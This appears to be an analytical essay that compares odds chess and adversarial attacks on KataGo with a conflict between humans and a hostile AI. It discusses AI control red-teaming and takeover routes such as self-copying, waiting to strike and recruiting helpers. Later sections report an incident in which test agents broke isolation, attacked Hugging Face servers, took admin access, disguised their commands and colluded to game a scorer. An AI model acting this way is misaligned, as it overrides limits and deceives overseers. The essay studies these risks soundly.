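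Wang and colleagues tried to beat KataGo without extra stones by training an attacker in games against a frozen copy of it. They could get the network's move probabilities for any position, but couldn't see its weights. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search used KataGo's own network to pick replies instead of looking for the best reply. This is exploitative play in which the probability of each reply comes from the opponent's own network.

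The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo sometimes passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. The attacker trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched with eight visits a move, the attacker won 15% of its games if it modelled only KataGo's network and 88% if it simulated KataGo's whole search.

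The researchers then barred KataGo from passing prematurely and trained a second attacker. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. According to Wang and colleagues, human experts can learn the trick and use it to beat several top Go programs. The attacker itself plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs.

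Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers trained a version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The third was the program with the different kind of network, which they built partly to see whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The table lists the results for these defences under those of the original attack.

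| KataGo version or other program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | attacker using a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
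| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different kind of network | adapted ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

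With these defences, KataGo learned to beat the attackers it trained against, and after nine rounds the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. But the researchers always found a new attacker that won often at some superhuman setting, usually with a small fraction of the computing used to train the defender. Most of the new attackers used another version of the ring. Humans find the versions similar and easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned them one at a time.

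Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side exploits the mistake and training doesn't correct it. More search also has limited benefit when the network misjudges the positions the search reaches.

A high rating doesn't rule out such a weakness, because it measures average results against ordinary opponents. Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position, which comes up in one of every 10,000 normal games. Removing the weakness would raise its average score by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little to notice. But an opponent that can reach the position in 97% of games against the program would win 97% of them.

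A score of 97% would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above KataGo, and KataGo is far above any amateur, yet amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings for the three fits all of these results. Blass made a milder version of this point when he objected to a single break-even rating at queen odds.

### How far the results can be compared

The attack on KataGo resembles Leela's odds play more closely than the other tests do, because the attacker and Leela both trained to exploit a particular kind of opponent. The main difference is that a frozen copy of KataGo is more predictable than a person. It repeats its mistake game after game, so the attacker needs only one trick and little other skill at Go. Leela has to set people many different problems and play excellent chess in between.

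The engines in the time-odds matches didn't model their opponents. Stockfish started from the normal position and beat Houdini because it judged positions better and searched more efficiently, so the result doesn't depend on human mistakes. This limits how much the result can explain about odds chess, where searching more nodes made Leela's results worse until search-contempt fixed the problem.

The handicaps have no common unit either. An 18-point lead in Go can't be converted into pawns, partly because the two games reward a small lead differently. Half a point is enough to win at Go, so Shin could give back 14 of his 18½ points in the second game and still win. A chess player who gives back most of an extra knight may be left with one extra pawn, and many such endgames are drawn.

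## Does odds chess show that humanity's greater resources would protect it?

Some people argue that humans should expect to lose a conflict with a much smarter AI, even if nobody can say how the AI would win, just as an amateur should expect to lose to a grandmaster at chess. Odds chess entered the debate about AI as a reply to this argument. titotal played Stockfish at odds to find out whether the argument still holds when the smarter side starts with less.

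### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, gave an early version of the argument that you can predict who will win without predicting their moves. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any position. He still expects Kasparov to win, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

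In *expected creative surprises* he adds that a surprising move by a stronger player makes him more confident that he will lose. One reader pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also surprising, but that those surprises make a win look more certain. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on predicting agents smarter than oneself, explains the difference with a thought experiment in which a person assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The person predicts the next move identically for both programs, but Deep Blue is far more likely to win. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so a move that looked unlikely is probably better than the person realised, while RandomBlue's unlikely moves are usually bad.

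Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, applied the chess comparison to a conflict between humanity and an AI. According to titotal, Miles sees no point in working through the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same case with Stockfish 17. It argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants.

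All these examples assume an ordinary game, in which both sides start with the same pieces. Yudkowsky remarks that he doesn't even need to know where in the city the drive begins. This is because a competent driver can reach the airport in time from any house in the city, though not from one a thousand kilometres away. To predict the result, he needs to know both how good the driver is and that the goal is within the driver's reach from the starting point.

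Ratings have the same limitation. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story about a club player who greatly overrates himself, defends Elo ratings against his complaint that no single number can describe a chess player. Another character answers that ratings work because results are mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. She adds that this could have turned out otherwise. But nearly all of those results come from games with an equal start, so they are weak evidence about a game in which one side has no queen.

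titotal's own results show how much the start matters. By the Elo formula, he should score about one point in 1.3 million even games against Stockfish 14. With an extra queen he won nine games out of ten, although Stockfish was just as skilful and wanted to win just as much.

### titotal's argument

From this result titotal argues roughly as follows:

1. A weak player can beat a vastly stronger one if he starts with an extra queen.
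2. So some imbalances of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.
3. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be far more intelligent than they are, but they would have far more resources.
4. So the AI might lose, and nobody should treat its victory as obvious.

He adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might, for the same reason, defeat a much smarter one that had escaped.

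titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. He thinks people would need much more than a 30% advantage in numbers, because generals have won battles against far larger armies. On the other hand, an AI that people caught early would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and it could face all the world's armed forces at once.

The experiment doesn't fully support step 2, because Stockfish's defeats show only that Stockfish couldn't overcome the loss of a queen against titotal. A better player might have managed it. But the rules of chess prove the general point without any games. Even a perfect player can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Between a full set and a lone king, there must be a handicap at which a given opponent starts to win more often than he loses. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the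 game can draw against any opponent, even a smarter one with no handicap. Arbital makes an exception for games that simple, where people already know the best play.

For this reason, several readers thought titotal had proved something nobody doubted. One said it was obvious that a person with enough extra options can beat something much smarter. Another said the experiment gave essentially no information about any important question, because knowing the handicap at which a club player beats Stockfish doesn't help us work out what humanity would need against an AI.

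A third reader disagreed, arguing that he would have become more worried about AI if Stockfish had kept winning under an overwhelming handicap, so the opposite result had to be at least weak evidence the other way. This seems right. How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected, and at least one reader had given titotal only a 1% chance of winning at queen odds and 50% with an extra queen and rook. He explained afterwards that he had imagined an 1100-rated player playing his normal game, and hadn't considered that a person would change strategy to suit the odds.

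Taken literally, Miles's remark denies that resources matter, but it may be that nobody, including Miles, would defend it for every imbalance. One reader who accepted titotal's thesis still thought that a very modest advantage in intelligence would win from almost any starting position in the real world. That reader and titotal agree that a threshold exists but disagree about where it is.

Step 3 depends on people discovering the AI early. Some readers objected that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would behave well until it was already winning. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory argues against picturing a battle between humans and AIs at all, partly because people, unlike chess players, can use every tool they have. A chess game can't test either objection.

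### How far off was the estimate?

titotal's experiment did seem to show roughly where the threshold lies in chess. An extra rook was too little for a player of his strength, and an extra queen was plenty. When LessWrong users reviewed the post more than a year later, one of them wrote that LeelaQueenOdds, the bot that starts without its queen, had severely undermined this main result. The reviewer voted against including the post among the best of its year. Another reviewer agreed that the post was wrong but was fond of it, because readers discussing it had predicted that an engine like Leela was possible.

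The error can be estimated from titotal's ratings. A score of 90% puts a player 382 Elo points above the break-even rating:

lead over the break-even rating = 400 × log₁₀(0.9 / 0.1) = 382

titotal had Lichess ratings of 1600 in rapid and 1200 in blitz, but he doesn't say how much time he took for the games against Stockfish. The table therefore makes the comparison both ways. The figure of 2000 for Leela in slower games comes from a reader who gave its range as 2000 to 2900, depending on the time control.

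| Lichess scale | Stockfish's break-even rating without its queen | Leela's break-even rating without its queen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1600 − 382 = about 1220 | about 2000 | about 780 |
| Blitz | 1200 − 382 = about 820 | about 2550 (5'+3") | about 1730 |

The rapid comparison is probably fairer. If titotal took his time, much of the difference in the blitz row comes from thinking time rather than the engines. Both rows are imprecise because ten games give only a rough estimate of a score. His true lead over Stockfish's break-even rating could be from about 40 to 1,000 points. Even at the bottom of that range, Leela's break-even rating in rapid would be more than 400 points above Stockfish's.

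The forum member who beat Stockfish 10–0 with an extra queen managed only one draw in five games against Leela. Even if the 10–0 counts as only a 90% score, the two results are more than 760 Elo points apart. The samples are tiny, but the time difference can't explain this gap, because he had more time against Leela, which should have helped him.

In rapid, titotal could therefore expect to score about 9% against Leela at queen odds, compared with the 90% he scored against Stockfish. To get back to 90%, he would need to make up the 780 Elo gap with extra material, about six points at 130 Elo per point or about eleven at Naphthalin's rate of 70. titotal measured a safe margin of nine points, but against Leela he would have needed roughly 15 to 20.

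This is an error in titotal's estimate of the threshold, and it doesn't affect the claim that one exists. A player stronger than titotal can still beat Leela when given an extra queen, and titotal could presumably beat it if given an extra queen, two rooks and a bishop. His reasoning from the games to the threshold was wrong because he treated Stockfish, an engine built for even games, as an example of what very high intelligence can do without a queen.

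There was already evidence that Stockfish was a poor guide. Readers mentioned that grandmaster Aman Hambleton had reached 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn on the third or fourth move of every game. Nakamura had reached 2500 in a similar series. This was easier than playing at full queen odds because the games were fast, and the sacrifice won a pawn and usually dragged the opponent's king out of position. Still, both men regularly beat players much better than titotal after giving up the queen, though they are far weaker than Stockfish in even games.

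### Superhuman skill is not omnipotence

Other writers used chess engines to argue that even superhuman intelligence has limits. They pointed out that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret way to win quickly. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. On this view, an engine wins by doing what good players do, only better and more consistently. A real superintelligence might therefore also be less mysterious than people fear.

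They took AlphaZero's rating as 3500 and a pawn as worth 200 Elo, estimated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and concluded that a 2500-rated grandmaster should reliably crush it. This was badly wrong in blitz for an engine trained to play without a queen, since Kaufman's break-even estimate for Leela at 3'+2" is about 850 points above their figure. They may well have been right about slow games. Nobody has measured Leela's break-even rating at queen odds in classical chess, but it falls so quickly as the human gets more time that 1500 is quite possible.

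The threshold for queen odds depends on the clock, so counting only the pieces ignores the human's thinking time, which is also a resource. An estimate of humanity's chances in a conflict with an AI could go wrong in the same way if it counted people, money or weapons but ignored how much time people would have to decide what to do.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses the engine's weaknesses to argue the opposite. Stockfish evaluates some positions worse than humans do. A reader of titotal's post gave an example in which Stockfish 14 put Black the equivalent of 15 pawns ahead, although White could draw just by moving his king. But Stockfish is rated about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, and would still beat the best human almost every time. An AI might likewise be worse than people at some things and still win a struggle for control.

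The two arguments are compatible. An engine can have clear limits and still be much too strong for its opponent, as Leela is for most people even when it starts without its queen. Those limits help only an opponent who can steer the game into positions where they matter.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests playing Leela to correct the common intuition that structural advantages usually outweigh intelligence. The analyst says it feels like playing chess while tired. The player keeps blundering, and wins don't seem difficult in hindsight. A friend of the analyst said a conversation about the bot made AI risk easier to understand.

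Odds games can fairly be used to show that greater resources don't guarantee a win, as long as they aren't taken to show that the more skilled side always wins. Many people who would have expected an extra queen to be decisive lose with it, and learn that having more resources is different from being able to use them. But a player who gets the same queen and an hour to think may learn that the extra resources are enough. The games are good evidence against being confident that humanity's greater resources would protect it, or that they wouldn't, but they are weak evidence of how strong any particular AI would be outside chess.

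### Estimating a safe margin from today's systems

Testing today's systems to learn how many restrictions would keep an AI harmless can give false reassurance, as titotal's result shows. Stockfish is a strong engine and played at its highest setting, but it lost consistently because its style of play was not suited to winning at material odds.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a rule that addresses this problem. It comes from AI control, the study of how to use AIs safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The red team, the people who play the attacker in a safety test, must be at least as good at finding attacks as the AI would be. If a red team that good fails, it's reasonable to expect the AI to fail too. Stockfish did not meet this condition as a stand-in for the best possible player at queen odds.

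The control researchers expect to meet the condition for the first AIs that are powerful enough to be very useful, though not for arbitrarily powerful ones. Their red team can take more time than the AI could, learn from failed attempts and know more about the defences. But Leela's development shows that the comparison also has to include skill at the specific task.

A general test, such as the engines' ordinary ratings, would also have missed the later improvement in odds games, so it would have given no reason to change the estimate. Leela was already nearly as strong as Stockfish in even games when titotal published his post. Less than two years later, a different search and further training that took little compute had made it far better at odds games.

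Testing with the best attacker available still gives only a lower bound on the margin that people need. A better attacker can only raise that bound, unless the earlier result was a fluke or the defenders improve. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes a guess that Leela could improve moderately, though not hugely. For example, Leela trains against an average of many human players, but it could instead study one opponent's past games to learn which mistakes that person makes. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that there had to be limits to what the bots could do, but that they kept passing the limits people had expected.

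People can also greatly overestimate the engine, so it doesn't follow that every handicap will eventually prove too small. Kaufman's forecast for two-knight odds in Jerusalem was too favourable to Leela, and the reader who gave titotal a 1% chance was too pessimistic by a factor of ninety. The history supports measuring with a system made for the task, then adding an allowance for improvements that nobody has made yet.

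That allowance has to be large, because a break-even handicap is nowhere near a safe one. One reader of titotal's post observed that people could catch a dangerous AI thousands of times and still lose everything the one time they were not strong enough. If people had titotal's 90% chance in each of ten independent encounters, they would win all ten only 35% of the time. To have a 99% chance of winning 100 encounters in a row, they would need to win each one with a probability of 99.99%. On the Elo scale that is 1,600 points above the break-even rating:

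400 × log₁₀(0.9999 / 0.0001) = 1,600

At 130 Elo per point, this would mean about twelve points of material beyond the handicap that makes the contest even. The calculation gives only a rough sense of the size of the problem, because the Elo formula is unreliable for gaps this large and real encounters would not be independent. A defence or an attack that works once may keep working.

The same reader thought it would be useful to find the equivalent of leaving the AI with only a king and three pawns, a position so weak that people could be almost certain of winning. Even then, everyone who builds AI would have to keep to that limit, although a system with more resources and abilities is more useful to its owner. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* raises a similar doubt about AI control. The analyst largely agrees with supporters of AI control about whether an AI near the human level could escape.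 But the analyst worries that when such an AI fails to solve the problems people set it, they will make it cleverer and give it more tools, as if returning a chess opponent's missing pieces, even as it looks more and more capable of escaping.

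## How does a real conflict differ from a game at odds?

In a game at odds, the handicap is fixed at the start, both players see the whole board, they take turns, and neither can unplug the other. None of this would be true of a conflict between people and an AI. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side, while the world's armed forces and the AI's need for electricity would favour people. Most of these differences seem to favour the side he says, but the evidence is uneven, and several help both sides.

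### Gaining resources along the way

An engine that starts without a queen can recover only by capturing material or promoting a pawn. An AI could make more of itself. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, estimates how many copies a company could run of the first AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Karnofsky assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training would then be enough for

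10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 317 million years. That is roughly 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more machines, so their number could keep growing.

This argument doesn't require the AI to be smarter than a person. An odds bot wins with fewer pieces because it plays better, but Karnofsky's AIs could win because they end up with the larger force. Both inputs to his arithmetic are guesses about a system he imagined arriving around 2036, and the copies would at first run on machines that people own. Growth outside computers would also be slower. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that an AI would need an energy industry and its equipment, just as people do.

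There is better evidence that AIs can gain access nobody gave them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could break into practice software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own programs on its servers. Agents also gained administrator rights on an internal OpenAI system.

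This happened on real companies' systems, so it is strong evidence that current AIs can take access without permission, but weaker evidence that they could keep it. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and by then they hadn't found the general way to fool the test's scoring program that they were looking for. However, OpenAI has said the intrusion into its own systems continued after that date.

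### Human helpers

Karnofsky also expects a hostile AI to recruit people through promises, deception or threats. A human ally could legally rent property and servers, and the authorities might not notice who was really using them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, which they compared to persuading a dog to part with a bone.

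Experiments on persuasion now give some reason to disagree with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, a human or an AI tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects in the table are relative to a non-political chat.

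| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

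The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than secretly renting a building for an AI.

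There is good evidence that AI can change opinions in a short conversation, but hardly any that it could recruit reliable accomplices. It might not need many. If one person in a million agreed to help, an AI that approached a hundred million people would find a hundred helpers, although the rest could report it.

### Hidden information

Chess players can see every piece on the board, but people might not know that a conflict with an AI had started, or who had started it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played the US president's senior security advisers, and one of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. Because the scenario was invented, the exercise shows what officials would want to know but provides little evidence of how well an AI could hide.

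The Hugging Face incident gives more direct evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as their target was the automatic scorer.

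Yet secrecy probably hurt these agents more than it helped them. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task in the test. Based on the test's research paper, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent the next few days trying to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and according to METR the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

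Hidden information therefore favours whichever side knows more about the other. An AI might hide its plans, but the people who run its machines can hide how they monitor it. In this case, the agents guessed wrong about the monitoring.

### Choosing when to start

An engine playing at queen odds has to start the game without its queen, but an AI in a real conflict could wait for a better position before acting. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a real chance of winning. In the meantime, he expects companies to put AIs in charge of more work, machines and perhaps weapons because it is profitable. An AI that waited could therefore lose its handicap before the conflict began.

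If an AI could wait for a better moment to attack, it could choose its own handicap, which would be the most important difference on the list. But the case that an AI could do this rests almost entirely on argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait. Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game, but thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators.

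Waiting is also risky. A company might replace the AI with a newer model with different goals, or find the security holes the AI was counting on. An AI that expected this might act early, while the odds were still against it.

### More possible actions

A chess position offers about thirty legal moves, while a person or an AI in the real world has far more options. One reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that having more options should help the smarter side, because superhuman play gains a great deal at chess while even perfect play gains nothing against a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. A reader of titotal's post gives a similar example from computer strategy games, where human players reliably beat the computer even though it often receives large amounts of extra resources at the higher difficulty levels. Many of those programs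 play badly, so the example doesn't show how a competent opponent with the same extra resources would do.

Barak and Edelman argue that the trend reverses for long-term plans. Small events have large and unpredictable consequences, so beyond some point even a brilliant planner can't predict better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. In test scores of Swedish men that they cite, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, below doctors at about 1.2, even though the company heads earned three times as much. They take this as a sign that raw intelligence matters less in jobs that require long-range decisions.

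The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI because they compare people within a narrow range of ability, and companies choose their leaders for many reasons besides intelligence. The point about unpredictability is stronger, but it applies mainly to plans that someone makes once and then follows. One reader of titotal's post observed that even a much smarter person would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead any better than the reader could. Another replied that the smarter person should still do better at two days. An AI could keep replanning over short periods, as a chess engine does after every move. Having more possible actions probably does favour the more intelligent side, but nobody has measured by how much.

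### Speed, without turns

Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, however fast it calculates. An AI in a real conflict wouldn't have to, and one of titotal's readers thinks it would be so much faster than people that they would be "like plants" to it.

Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to measuring how much speed matters. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length and made it wait about as long as a debater would. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared; the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error under two points either way. The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that the AI's lead came from producing more text faster, and that at a human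 pace it was about as persuasive as a very good debater.

Speed also helped the agents at Hugging Face. Early on the morning of 11 July, one of them found a way in, and by the afternoon another was running programs on the company's servers. Time to think helps people a great deal in odds chess, and an AI that forced them to decide quickly would remove much of that advantage.

Neither side in a real conflict has to wait for its turn. People can cut off an attacker's access, disconnect its machines and warn everyone else at the same time, which would be like making several chess moves in a row, but they first have to notice the attack and agree on what to do. An AI's speed would also matter less in the physical world. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expects that an AI asked to design a fusion power plant would run imperfect simulations and then need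 experiments, as a human engineer would. Faster thinking can reduce the number of experiments, but it doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting.

### The larger starting advantage

If people discovered a hostile AI today while it was still confined to one company's computers, their advantage in soldiers, factories and money would be far greater than a chess player's advantage from an extra queen. It's less certain that they could use all of it. A chess player decides where the pieces go, but governments and companies have their own interests, and some might hope to profit from the AI.

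People also own the power stations and the computers. Hugging Face's response in July shows that removing an AI's access can stop it, at least when the AI depends on a system that somebody controls. It would be harder once the AI had spread. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres, and that stopping one that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, has looked at three things the United States could in theory do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world:

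- setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, which can damage electronics over a wide area
- shutting down the global internet
- using specialised AI against it

The first two would also do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. Control of hardware is therefore a strong advantage early in a conflict but a much weaker one later, when using it could harm people almost as much as it harmed the AI. Karnofsky thinks even a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a huge number of AIs.

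### Help from other AIs

The prize rules for odds chess forbid players from using an engine, but people in a real conflict would certainly use AI help. A player with an extra queen who could use Stockfish would almost never lose to Leela, because Stockfish would find the replies that humans overlook. Barak and Edelman therefore think the comparison should be between an AI with long-term plans of its own and people who have AI helpers. They don't expect a company run entirely by AI to have an insurmountable lead over a competitor run by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

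Help from AIs could be people's greatest advantage, provided those AIs stay on their side. Karnofsky thinks that having many companies and governments with their own AIs wouldn't help if those AIs were willing to cooperate against people. Agents cooperated readily in the July attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon took part. A copy of the METR report on LessWrong describes one agent that refused to take part after recognising the attack as malicious.

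OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents, and most of those that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how an average AI would behave. The investigators read the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Greenblatt says accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. There is no sign that it tried to mislead them, but people who rely on AI to investigate AI may find few models that are both capable and clearly uninvolved.

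### Could an AI practise?

Leela was mediocre at playing without a queen until it was trained to do so. The odds networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games against simulated human opponents, and losing a game did no harm. Each game had exact rules and a clear result, and the next could start immediately.

No AI could rehearse a whole conflict with humanity the way an engine can rehearse a game at odds. It would need a simulation of governments, armies and markets accurate enough to learn from, and it could check that simulation against reality only by acting in the real world. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes AI control researchers who count this among an AI's main disadvantages. Unlike a human tester, an AI whose attack fails may get caught, and even if it isn't caught, it may not remember the attempt.

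The July incident weakens that argument a little. Agents recruited others that had little left to lose, and the recruits ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks. Some crashed or ended their runs early, but their findings stayed on the message board for the rest. A group of copies loses little from a failure if most of them survive and someone records the result. Such practice can continue only while the people in charge don't notice or don't react. The agents were also practising particular computer attacks, which are much easier to repeat than a war.

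Training on human text might replace some of the missing practice. To exploit an opponent, a player has to estimate how likely each reply is and how good the resulting position would be. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can predict fairly well how people answer one another, which gives it something like the probabilities. Text alone doesn't provide the values of the positions, which Leela's network learned from the results of its practice games. Histories and memoirs describe how only a few conflicts ended, none of which involved an AI.

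The persuasion experiments suggest that AI can learn much of a skill by reading, at least in some areas. The AI systems were general-purpose models with written instructions, and at a human pace they matched elite debaters who had prepared for about 16 hours and had about 25 practice conversations. However, the instructions drew on earlier experiments that had identified the best strategy, so people had done some of the practising for them. The results also don't show that AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims explained most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups.

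In the Hugging Face incident, the agents misunderstood the scorer because they had learned about it from a paper that didn't describe the version OpenAI was using. A few trial submissions would have corrected the mistake, much as a few thousand games correct an odds network. An AI that has only read about its opponents may have a good idea of how people usually behave and still be wrong about the particular people and systems it faces.

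People would also lack practice. Chess players who beat the odds bots often had to lose dozens or hundreds of games first, and nobody could lose a real conflict that many times. People can still hold exercises such as RAND's and learn from incidents that do limited damage, provided companies report them. In a sudden attack, lack of practice would probably hurt the AI more, because it would be attempting something that has never been done and might have only one chance. Over a longer conflict, the advantage would go to whichever side learned faster.

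### No points and no ratings

A conflict between people and AI has no equivalent of chess's piece values or Elo ratings. Chess players can argue about whether a rook is worth four points or five, but they agree on what a point is and on how to calculate an Elo rating. With enough games, they can work out how many rating points offset a missing piece.

Even the number of AIs is ambiguous. Given enough machines, the computing in Karnofsky's example would support 317 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, or 3.8 billion for a month, equal to about 76%. Neither figure measures how much one copy's work is worth compared with a person's, or how many copies would offset control of the power supply.

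In a real conflict, it isn't always clear what counts as a resource and what counts as skill. One of titotal's readers argued that an AI trained on nearly all the world's information has a huge advantage in resources, but one could just as reasonably call that knowledge part of its intelligence. In chess the two are separate, because a player's knowledge doesn't change how many pieces they start with.

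Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is an expert's impression from close up, so it deserves attention. But nobody can check the figure, because an AI takeover has never happened. Another investigator could choose a very different number, and neither could be proved wrong.

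Researchers can measure some of the individual skills. The slowed-down AI in the persuasion experiment was in effect playing at odds, and it was evenly matched with coached debaters when it was limited to about fifty words a message and delayed by about a minute and a half. Similar tests could find the handicap at which an AI and a human team are equally good at breaking into a computer system or detecting an intruder. Researchers would still have no common scale for comparing seconds of delay in a conversation with control of a data centre. In chess, that scale came from thousands of games with known results.
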